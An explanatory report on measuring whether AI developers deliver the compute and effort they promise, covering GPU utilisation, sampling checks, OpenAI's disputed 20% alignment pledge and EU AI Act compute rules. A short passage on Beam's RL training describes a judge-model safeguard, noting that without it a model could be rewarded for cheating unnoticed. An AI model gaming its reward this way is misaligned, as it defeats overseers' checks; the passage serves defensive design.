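# Measuring delivered versus specified effort in AI training and deployment

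## What it means for effort to be specified and delivered

AI developers often state in advance how much of a resource they will put into a task. A company announces that a fixed share of its computing power will go to safety research, plans a training run of a certain size, promises outside testers a number of days with a new model, or sells a setting that makes the model reason for longer. Laws and contracts also set amounts. If a company says it will spend a million dollars' worth of computing on testing a model for dangerous abilities, how would anyone know that it did? This question has already come up in public. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reaffirmed in 2024 a pledge to devote at least 20% of the company's computing resources to safety, after former OpenAI safety researcher Jan Leike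 had claimed that the company was not keeping it.

*Specified effort* is the amount and kind of resource that a developer is supposed to apply under a pledge, plan, rule or setting. *Delivered effort* is the amount and kind the developer actually applied to the stated purpose. The *share delivered* is delivered effort divided by specified effort, with both measured in the same unit over the same period. If a developer promises testers ten days with a model and gives them six, the share delivered is 60%.

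The ratio of delivered to specified effort is usually hard to calculate because almost nobody observes delivered effort directly. People infer it from a *proxy*, a quantity that is easier to observe, such as the number of chips a company rented.

### Units

The basic unit of training compute is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, such as the addition or multiplication of two numbers. Companies more often measure compute in *GPU-hours*. A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI training, and a GPU-hour is one such chip reserved for one hour, whether or not it did useful work. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires the chip's peak speed and its *utilisation*, the fraction of that peak that a workload achieves. Nvidia's H100 chip, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses as its standard for comparing companies' computing capacity, has a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per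 second on 8-bit numbers. An hour at that speed would come to about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, far more than one chip achieves in an hour of real training.

Text comes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers calculate utilisation from them: *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula as the tokens a system processes per second, times the FLOP each token requires, divided by the peak speed of the hardware. (Regulators have their own formulas for adding up the compute of a whole training run.)

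Different stages of a model's development call for different units of effort. In *pretraining*, developers feed a model huge amounts of varied data to give it a broad base of information (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). They usually state the size of this stage in tokens. *Fine-tuning* trains the resulting model further on narrower data to improve it in a particular area. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. Its natural unit is the *episode*, one attempt by the model at a training task, which a program or another model then scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the company Reflection built its first open-weight model, reports 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by more than 100 million RL episodes over four weeks. Episodes vary greatly in length, so their number is a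 poor measure of compute unless their lengths are also known.

Many recent models also write a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before the answer, which is also measured in tokens. Outside testing is usually measured in days of access, sometimes with a limit on tokens, but what testers learn also depends on how skilfully they bring out a model's best performance.

### Four ways to fall short

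Sometimes the developer never allocates the resource, as when a safety team asks for chips and does not get them. Outsiders have trouble seeing this because large developers pool their computers and move work among them. Anthropic describes its compute in its IPO filing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

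A developer may also allocate chips and leave them idle. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) monitored a university cluster of 319 GPUs for several months and found that half of the jobs used, on average, less than 5% of the chips' computing units. Each job normally had its GPU to itself for the length of the reservation, so the allocation records would not have shown how little the chips were used. A university cluster is a poor guide to how a large company runs its biggest training job, but *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026), which reviews earlier work on commercial clusters, also notes that a high allocation rate need not mean high output.

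A computing site can also end up doing work other than what it was built for. Elon Musk's AI company xAI built a very large site, Colossus, for its own models. TechRadar's *Sell compute because we can’t compete*, citing the New York Times, says that xAI used less than half of the site's capacity in the previous year, and that Musk's SpaceX now leases computing capacity to Anthropic for a reported $3.1 billion a month. No one has shown that this broke a promise, but it illustrates the limits of counting hardware. An outsider who counted the installed chips would have got the same total whether they were training xAI's models, training Anthropic's, or sitting idle.

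The gap is hardest to see when the developer uses the resource as planned but defectively. In Beam's RL training, where the feature was switched on, a separate judge model reviewed attempts that had passed the automated checks and could overrule the pass. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a safeguard for when the judge did not respond. After several failed tries, the system discarded the episode so that an unreviewed pass could not earn a reward. Without this safeguard, if the judge went down for a week, the model could be rewarded for cheating while the week's GPU-hours and episode counts looked normal.

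### A worked example

A company plans a training run on 1,000 GPUs for 30 days. That is 1,000 × 30 × 24 = 720,000 GPU-hours, and the engineers expect a utilisation of 45%. In the event only 90% of the chips are available. Those chips run 90% of the time, and while they run they reach a utilisation of 40%. The share delivered is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.40/0.45 = 0.72,

or 72%. What an observer sees depends on where in this chain the observer looks.

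| What one counts | GPU-hours | Share of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on the invoice | 720,000 | 100% |
| Chips available | 648,000 | 90% |
| Chips available and running | 583,200 | 81% |
| Running time, scaled down for the lower utilisation | 518,400 | 72% |

Large computing contracts often require the customer to pay 100% of the agreed amount, however much it uses. Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, and about 80% of that is non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Its agreement with Amazon sets a minimum of $110 billion through April 2036, and if Anthropic spends less, it pays the difference, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Proof that Amazon received the $110 billion would therefore show little beyond the payment itself.

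If anything, the utilisation figures in the example are high. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises engineers to aim for above 40% and to look for a fault when utilisation is below 30%. A researcher at an xAI rival told The Information (*Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*) that most of xAI's competitors found 40% difficult to exceed, while an internal memo put xAI's own figure at around 11%.

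Reflection's pretraining of Beam shows the same chain of losses in a real run. The run used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, about 3.2 million GPU-hours. *Beam Model Technical Report* defines *goodput* as the fraction of total time spent on steps that survive in the final training run, and reports 77.0%. The remaining time was roughly five days. For 1.7 of those days, the cluster was used for other purposes. The rest was lost to failures. The run had to recover 103 times, and each crash could also erase the progress made since the last saved copy. After a restart, the GPUs took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of their normal utilisation. Reflection counts this last loss under utilisation, which was 21% in steady running and 18% on average.

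Suppose the specification had called for all 6,144 chips to run at the steady 21% for the whole 21.9 days. The share delivered would be about 0.77 × 18/21, or 66%. This is rough, since the two measurements may not cover quite the same steps. Reflection made no such promise, and a sensible plan would have allowed for breakdowns. The share also depends on the period chosen. If the 1.7 days of other work do not count as part of the run, goodput rises to about 83% and the share to about 72%, even though the chips performed no extra operations. Any quoted share depends on choices like these, so readers should want to know what they were.

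Utilisation also depends on how it is counted. Reflection divides by a particular peak speed for its chip and leaves out one class of operations that made up about 2% of the total in pretraining, and another company could count differently. This does no harm in a ratio between planned and achieved utilisation if both follow the same convention, but comparing Reflection's 21% with another company's 40% is risky.

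### Three kinds of evidence

Records of inputs are the easiest evidence to obtain. Invoices, reservation logs, staff timesheets and electricity readings exist anyway, and often a second party, such as the cloud provider, holds a copy. They can reveal that the developer never bought or never assigned a resource. They are much less reliable for showing whether a resource sat idle. Even electricity readings can mislead, because a GPU can keep drawing power while doing almost no useful work. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) finds that this state accounts for a non-trivial share of GPU energy use. Records of inputs are even less reliable for showing what a resource was used for. Tom's Hardware worked out from Anthropic's accounts that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to serving customers.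 It estimated that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use combined, but nobody could calculate from those figures how much went to safety research.

One can instead measure outcomes, meaning what the effort was supposed to produce. This offers the best chance of noticing work that went wrong while every log looked normal, but it is a very indirect measure of effort. On Reflection's own tests, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. One cannot tell from those figures whether Beam received the full planned safety training or half of it. A developer with better data might reach them with half the episodes, while one with a bad method might deliver all the effort it promised and still miss them. Inferring effort from results requires a reliable relation between the two, which does not exist for most safety work.

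The most demanding evidence is *re-execution*, in which someone else re-runs part of the declared work and compares the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking that a developer ran its declared workload by re-running randomly chosen parts of the program. Re-running a complete training job would be expensive and still inconclusive because, as *SciCheck* (2026) points out, two honest runs of the same procedure from different random starting points end with different and equally valid parameters (the numbers that make up the model). A verifier can only test whether the result of a whole run looks genuine, and such a test will sometimes reject honest developers and accept dishonest ones. Short stretches are easier to check, because if the developer has committed to a starting state and a sequence of data, re-running a few steps will give the same results up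 to small rounding differences.

Re-execution checks only that the declared program gives the declared result. If the program contains a mistake, the verifier will reproduce it. Re-running declared work cannot reveal undeclared work or idle chips, so a verifier also needs an independent account of how the hardware was used.

### How many checks are enough

Since nobody can check everything, it helps to know what a random sample can find. Suppose a fault affects a share *f* of the items, which could be training steps, episodes or answers to customers. One random check misses the fault with probability 1 − *f*. If the checks are independent, *n* of them all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding the fault at least once is

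1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1% of items have a fault, checking 100 randomly chosen items gives a 63% chance of finding at least one faulty item, and reaching a 95% chance takes 299 checks. Reaching 95% takes 29 checks if 10% of items have the fault, and about 3,000 if 0.1% do.

For a given fault rate, the chance that random checks will find a fault barely depends on the total number of items. If 1% of Beam's 100 million RL episodes had been faulty, 299 random checks would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one of the million bad episodes. By the same formula, 299 checks without a fault are fairly good evidence against a fault rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in ten thousand.

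All this assumes that the sample is random, that the developer cannot predict it, and that a checker who looks at a faulty item recognises the fault. For an auditor with a log of several million episodes, the last assumption would probably fail most often in practice.

If a checker recognises only half of the faulty items, *f* in the formula becomes *f*/2, and the 299 checks become 598. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs by inspecting chips, makes a similar correction by multiplying the chance of picking a chip that took part in the run by the chance that the chip holds a usable record of it. If a mistake in the scoring program affects every episode, *f* is 1 and a single check is enough, provided that the checker understands what the program was meant to do.

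### Implementation fidelity

Public health researchers met this problem well before AI developers did. When a school's programme against violence or a clinic's programme against addiction gets disappointing results, the programme itself may have failed, or the staff may never really have carried it out. Researchers call the second possibility low *implementation fidelity*. Fidelity is the degree to which people deliver a programme as its designers intended. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson et al., 2007) reviewed the competing definitions and put adherence at the centre, meaning whether the staff delivered the right content to the right people, as often and for as long as the design required. Researchers call the quantitative part of adherence the *dose*.

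One of their examples effectively measures the share delivered, though it doesn't use that term. Staff at a residential treatment programme for adolescents with substance abuse problems logged their hours of service, and evaluators compared the log with the hours in the programme's design. Only about half of the required time had gone into the prescribed activities. To assess content, the evaluators of a parenting programme went beyond logs and had trained coders score videotapes of the sessions. This is closer to reading the transcripts of RL episodes than to counting the episodes.

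The field also separates the dose delivered from the dose received. *Uptake of an App-Based Case Management Service*, an evaluation of an HIV service in China, counted the articles and reminders its app sent as dose delivered, and how much the men engaged with the material as dose received. Similarly, if a tester gets ten days with a model but can use only four of them, the dose delivered is ten days and the dose received is four.

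Evaluators call it a *Type III error* to judge a programme by its results without checking whether anyone delivered it. The same error can occur in AI. If a model behaves badly after safety training, the method may be poor, or the developer may have applied only a fraction of it, and the two problems need different remedies.

Carroll and colleagues said that their framework still needed empirical testing. *A rehabilitation intervention to improve recovery after delirium in older people* cites a later review of 20 empirical studies that found the framework effective, and uses a modified version of it. Two of the 2007 observations seem especially relevant to promises about compute. Studies that measured fidelity rarely found it to be high, even where nobody had an obvious motive to cheat. And in a study of guidelines for family doctors, the doctors were almost twice as likely to follow clear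 and detailed recommendations as vague ones, although this was based on the doctors' own reports.

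## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute for alignment research

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute to research on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. This is the best-known promise about compute in AI, but it was vague about almost everything needed to measure whether OpenAI kept it. The company made the pledge when it founded a team called Superalignment to find out how people could keep control of *superintelligence*, meaning AI much smarter than any human. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and whether the company kept the pledge is still in dispute.

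### The wording

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains the pledge twice, in slightly different words. The company first announces that it is starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later it writes that, over four years, the same share of that compute will go towards "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

Both versions cover only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The second adds a period ending in July 2027. Neither gives a schedule or an amount in chips, GPU-hours or dollars.

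The two versions also differ in who or what receives the compute. Most readers of the first would take "this effort" to mean the new team. In the second, the compute goes to a problem, and OpenAI adds that it expects many teams to contribute, although the new team is its "chief basic research bet".

People almost immediately dropped the words "secured to date" when describing the pledge, which made it seem much larger than the one OpenAI wrote down. Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post moved the time limit, writing that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years". By 2026, Tech Brew was describing the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power for the Superalignment team.

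### What the team received

The first detailed evidence on whether OpenAI delivered the compute came from a Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024). About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

They said OpenAI divides its compute among teams in a budget that it reassesses every quarter, and that Superalignment's regular allocation was far below the pledge. Between budget meetings, researchers can ask for "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for new projects, but according to them, senior managers routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions, they said. McGrew,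 Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

The refused requests make it unlikely that the team, which had about 25 people, got little compute simply because it was too small to use more. It kept asking for more, and one source said that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortfall began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire Altman, Altman returned, and the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another said the problems had been there from the start. If that person is right, the shortfall had little to do with the boardroom fight, and OpenAI probably never budgeted for the pledge.

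All of these sources were anonymous because, they said, they feared losing their jobs or their *vested equity*, the shares in the company they had already earned. Former members of a disbanded team may well hold a grudge, but they also had a lot to lose by talking. Leike supported part of their account under his own name, writing after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him in reply and described an approach to safety built on rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn understood this as a move towards testing the models then in development and away from theoretical work on future ones.

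In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on the Superalignment team or closely with it said its actual resources were between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. Some of the four may also have talked to Kahn, so the two groups of sources may include fewer than ten different people.

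A researcher on the team told the New Yorker that most of this compute was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had its worst chips. If the four people were counting GPU-hours, the team's share of OpenAI's computing power could be even smaller. For example, 2% of a company's GPU-hours, on chips a third as fast as the average, is only about 0.7% of its computing power. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but its quoted denial does not cover the 1–2% figure.

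According to the same article, Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If this second-hand account of a private conversation is accurate, her remark is the most damaging evidence in the affair, because it would mean a senior executive did not regard the 20% as a plan.

### OpenAI's account

In July 2024 five members of the US Senate (2024) sent Altman twelve questions. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% "of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They wanted to know what steps it was taking if so, and the actual percentage if not.

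The senators' version of the pledge left out "secured to date", which made it much larger. It also replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, a much easier commitment to meet. The senators had asked OpenAI for a number only if its answer was no.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was upholding its commitment. He wrote that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety over a multi-year period, and that it had always meant this for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) described this as a promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, again omitting the limit to compute already secured. The next day Altman posted that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company", as NDTV reported.

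This mostly fits the wording of the 2023 pledge on who would receive the compute. OpenAI had said it expected many teams to contribute, so compute for alignment work elsewhere in the company could fairly count. Kahn's sources and the New Yorker's described what one team received, and neither investigation measured how much went to alignment work on other teams.

Counting everything a company might call safety work towards the 20% doesn't fit the pledge's purpose. The 2023 pledge was for superintelligence alignment, and in the same announcement OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts on the safety of current models and on misuse, bias and disinformation. If those efforts counted, OpenAI could have met part of the pledge with work it was already doing. The announcement does partly support a broader reading, because OpenAI expected contributions "from developing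 new methods to scaling them up to deployment". That would include some training of commercial products, provided that it used methods meant for superintelligence, but not all safety work.

### The denominator

The size of OpenAI's pledge depends on what the 20% is a percentage of. Let *S* be the computing that OpenAI could do in one year with the capacity it had secured by July 2023. On the narrowest reading, the company owed 20% of *S* in total, or 5% of *S* a year if spread evenly over four years.

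Now suppose that OpenAI's total use was *S* in the first year and doubled every year after that. The doubling is an assumption to make the arithmetic easy, not an estimate of how fast the company grew. Its use would then be *S*, 2*S*, 4*S* and 8*S*, and the same 5% of *S* would make up 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and finally about 0.6% of everything the company ran. In general, if use grows by a factor *g* each year, the share in year *t* is

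5% / *g*^(*t* − 1).

With no growth it stays at 5%. If use triples each year, it falls to about 0.2% in the fourth year.

Other readings of the pledge give very different results. One of Kahn's sources said there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The table shows these schedules next to the version of the pledge that much of the press described. The last column shows the share delivered in the first year, based on the New Yorker's figure of 1–2% and assuming that no other team did work that counted toward the pledge.

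| Reading of the pledge | Total owed over four years | Share of company's use, years 1 to 4 | Share delivered in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of *S*, spread evenly | 0.2 *S* | 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.6% | 20–40% |
| 20% of *S*, with 1% of *S* in each of the first three years and 17% in the last | 0.2 *S* | 1%, 0.5%, 0.25%, 2.1% | 100% or more |
| 20% of *S* in every year | 0.8 *S* | 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 5–10% |
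| 20% of all compute in every year | 3 *S* | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 5–10% |

The largest version of the pledge is 15 times as much compute as the smallest. Based on the evidence from the four people, OpenAI delivered between a twentieth and all of the compute it owed in the first year.

The table also affects how to interpret Kahn's central finding, that the team never received close to 20%. If OpenAI had spread 20% of *S* evenly over 48 months, the team would have been due only about 4% of *S* when it closed after ten months, so the finding does not prove that OpenAI was behind schedule. The 1–2% figure is better evidence, because it is below even that 4%. Only a schedule that left nearly all of the compute to the end would excuse it. If OpenAI had planned such a schedule, it could have told the team, but by this account the team heard nothing of the kind.

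The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI can still say that it has not broken the pledge. As its total compute grows, keeping the pledge would take a smaller share of it. If OpenAI had delivered nothing before the fourth year, delivering the whole 20% of *S* in that year would take only 2.5% of the company's compute for the year, at the assumed rate of growth.

Even *S* is uncertain, because "secured" might mean only chips that OpenAI was already using or might include capacity under contract for later years. If OpenAI had already signed contracts for everything it would use until 2027, the smallest and largest readings would give the same amount. The New Yorker valued the pledged compute at potentially more than a billion dollars, which would make the total worth over $5 billion, but OpenAI's announcement contains no figure to compare this with.

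### What a checkable pledge would state

OpenAI could have avoided most of this dispute by adding a few sentences to its pledge, most usefully one that specified an amount of compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the capacity secured by July 2023 came to 100 million GPU-hours a year on a named type of chip. OpenAI could have promised 20 million GPU-hours on that chip for superintelligence alignment by July 2027, with at least 4 million in every twelve months and a fixed rate for converting hours on older chips. An auditor would then need only a running total of the hours used. But a fixed amount becomes a smaller share of a company's compute as the company grows. Pledging a percentage of all compute avoids this problem but requires the auditor to know the company's total as well, which developers tend not to disclose.

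The pledge period needs a schedule as well as an end date, because delay can do more harm than the total suggests. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a developer that divides its compute among customers, safety research and *capability research*, the work of making AI systems more powerful. When the extra safety compute comes from customers, the best plan under the model's main assumptions is to spend more of it early. This plan cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. These probabilities are model inputs and outputs, not forecasts, but the reason for spending early applies more widely. Safety knowledge is useful only if it arrives before the systems that need it. If OpenAI fulfilled its entire pledge in 2027, the research would come too late for the models it released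 before then.

In Gan's model, committing early to a constant share of compute for safety has little downside unless safety work also makes models more capable. This weakens an objection companies might raise, that nobody can sensibly commit compute to safety before knowing how productive the research will be. But the exception is large in practice. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product, and a company that may count all such work as safety can meet almost any quota without changing its plans. A checkable pledge therefore needs a definition of safety work, with examples of what counts and what doesn't. It would also help to state where the compute will come from. Two companies could deliver the same share with quite different effects, because Gan finds that taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers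 does not.

When OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, it said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This is a different quantity from the 20% pledged in 2023. It measures the extra compute used to monitor AI systems at work, which is a sixth of the new total. Monitoring current systems is not research on how to align a superintelligence, but OpenAI could arguably count it toward the pledge under the loose description in the 2024 letter.

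Finally, someone has to report the result. OpenAI told the senators that it was keeping the pledge but gave no percentage. The quarterly budgets and the log of refused flex requests would probably settle most of the dispute about the Superalignment team. A pledge could require the company to show such records to someone with no role in allocating the compute. Gan describes a stronger proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which would set a minimum share of compute for safety research and require that research to be transparent.

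### Published shares, staff and papers

At least one developer has published the share of its compute used for safety work. In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes compute allocation as one of three measures, and said it planned to have outside evaluators monitor such figures. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July, and AI-driven research and development about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

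Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported instead that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources go to "safety monitoring", depending on the task. This range most likely merges the two separate estimates. The EconoTimes version is safer to use because it specifies the week and the denominator.

This figure is a share of research and development compute, which excludes the compute that serves customers. In the Tom's Hardware estimate of Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026, training, research and internal use made up at least 66% of the compute bill. If the same proportion held in July, safety work took about 4% of total compute. This rough conversion could be well off, because it applies a share of spending over half a year to compute use in a single week.

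The 4% covers all safety work at Anthropic in 2026, while the 1–2% covers a single team at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, so the two are not directly comparable. Anthropic's figure is also the company's own estimate for one week, which may not be typical. Still, OpenAI did not give the senators a figure of this kind. The figure also shows that a pledge may be a poor measure of effort. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every year, the company could deliver every GPU-hour of the narrow pledge at an even pace and still use a smaller share of its compute for alignment in 2026 than Anthropic, by its own estimate, used for safety.

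When developers publish no compute figures, outsiders often count safety staff instead. Headcount is fairly easy to estimate from author lists, job advertisements and resignation posts, and a sudden drop is informative. Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left OpenAI in the months around the departures of Sutskever and Leike. But a headcount would have missed the problem at Superalignment while it was going on, because the team had about 25 people but lacked GPUs. A company-wide count might not have fallen when the team closed either, because OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups, and whether they still counted as safety researchers depends on what they did there.

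Paper counts have similar problems as a measure of effort. In December 2023 the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one. According to sources, the team was already short of compute, yet anyone tracking publications would have seen a productive new group. A paper can take a few hundred GPU-hours or several million, it appears months after the work, and companies choose which results to release. A long silence from a team that used to publish is a reason to ask questions, though the company may just have become more secretive.

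Staff counts are also becoming less useful because AI agents now do some of the work. Scripps News reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering inside Anthropic at any given time. How many of them work on safety, and for how long, depends on how the company allocates its compute, which can't be seen from a list of employees.

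## How the EU counts the compute in a training run

OpenAI never settled which computing would count towards its 20%. The European Union had to settle that kind of question because, under its AI Act, the compute that goes into a model determines which developers face the law's strictest duties. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidance on how to add up the compute in a training run. The Act doesn't tell developers how much compute to use, but the same arithmetic can be used to compare a planned run with the one that took place.

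### Why the law needs a number

The strictest duties concern "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", mainly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A *provider*, the Act's word for a company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name, must evaluate such a model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Capabilities are hard to measure, and can't be measured before a model exists, so the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

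A company sets aside chips for a big training run before it starts, so it can estimate its total compute in advance. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should make that estimate before the main pretraining run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the calculation. If it is below, the provider should track the compute it actually uses, since later training could push the model over the threshold. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but must supply evidence. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the class.

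*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls training compute the best available proxy for a model's capability before release. Training compute also tracks cost, so a threshold mostly affects companies with a lot of money. But the study finds that the link between training compute and capability is weakening, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same level and because part of reasoning models' ability comes from compute used after training, while they answer.

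Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, which amounts to a tenfold increase about every year and a half. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold instead, if the aim is to cover every model of a given ability. The right number therefore depends on whether the regulator wants to monitor the frontier or a fixed level of capability, which they see as a policy question that science can't settle.

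The threshold has not changed so far. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists no change to it. In late August 2026 the European Commission still offered the July 2025 guidelines for download. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

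### Counting from the hardware

The annex to the guidelines describes two methods. The first starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

*C* is the training compute in FLOP. *N* is the number of chips, and *L* is how long they were in use, in seconds. *H* is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and *U* is the average utilisation over that time. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

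One of the European Commission's worked examples is an image model that took 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chip. Multiplying the hours by 3,600 gives *N* × *L* in chip-seconds. With a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

The examples assume 50% utilisation, but the formula uses the utilisation that the provider achieved or expects to achieve, and the difference can be large. Another example is a language model with one billion parameters and 370,000 hours on H100 chips, which comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 50%. By the annex's second method, a model of that size would need about 110 trillion training tokens to use that much compute. The most heavily trained models in the Commission's other examples had 36 trillion. Most likely the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or the hours included other work.

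The Commission's value of *H* for the H100 is 989 trillion FLOP per second, the chip's peak on 16-bit numbers. The peak on 8-bit numbers is twice that. All operations count equally in the EU total, whatever their precision. A provider may use either peak, but it must measure utilisation against the same one. A utilisation of 40% against the 16-bit peak is 20% against the 8-bit peak, so mixing them up doubles or halves the result.

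### Counting from the model

The second method ignores the chips and works out how many operations the training required. In general this is the number of passes through the model multiplied by the operations in each pass. For many large language models it simplifies to

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in training, counting a token again each time the model trains on it.

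The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, it multiplies roughly one number by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass calculates how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. Another of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, so its training used about 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 = 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

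This shortcut is for *dense* models, which use all their parameters to process each token. Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so putting the full parameter count into the formula would overstate their compute.

The shortcut also leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in its context, which grows with the length of the text. The Commission's footnote allows this when the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, a test that almost every language model passes. For training on long documents, the test that matters is the one in the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which the Commission cites for the formula. That test compares a twelfth of the context length with the width of the model's layers, a far smaller number than the parameter count.

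### The 30% margin

A provider may use any method to estimate the compute, provided that in its best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It should also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties.

If a company reports 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure should lie between 1.4 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^25. This generous margin doesn't affect the company's duties, because the whole range is above the threshold. The margin matters most for estimates just below the threshold. A company that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, so it needs to keep counting after the run begins.

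A 30% margin is very loose for comparing planned with delivered effort. A company could deliver three quarters of a planned run, report the planned figure and still be within the margin.

### What goes into the total

The Act counts compute meant to enhance the model's capabilities before release. The Commission turns this into a general rule that a provider should include all compute that contributed to those capabilities. It also gives examples of compute that counts and compute that does not.

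| Use of compute | Include it? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that directly changes the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training text written by a model), including what the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not required |
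| Evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | Not required |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | Not required |
| Training a parent model for distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the parent | Not required |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | Not required |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Not required |

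The rule on discarded data can add substantially to the total. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed the whole batch to find the ten. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. For a model with 400 billion parameters, generating a trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the developer must count all of it even if it keeps only a tenth of the text.

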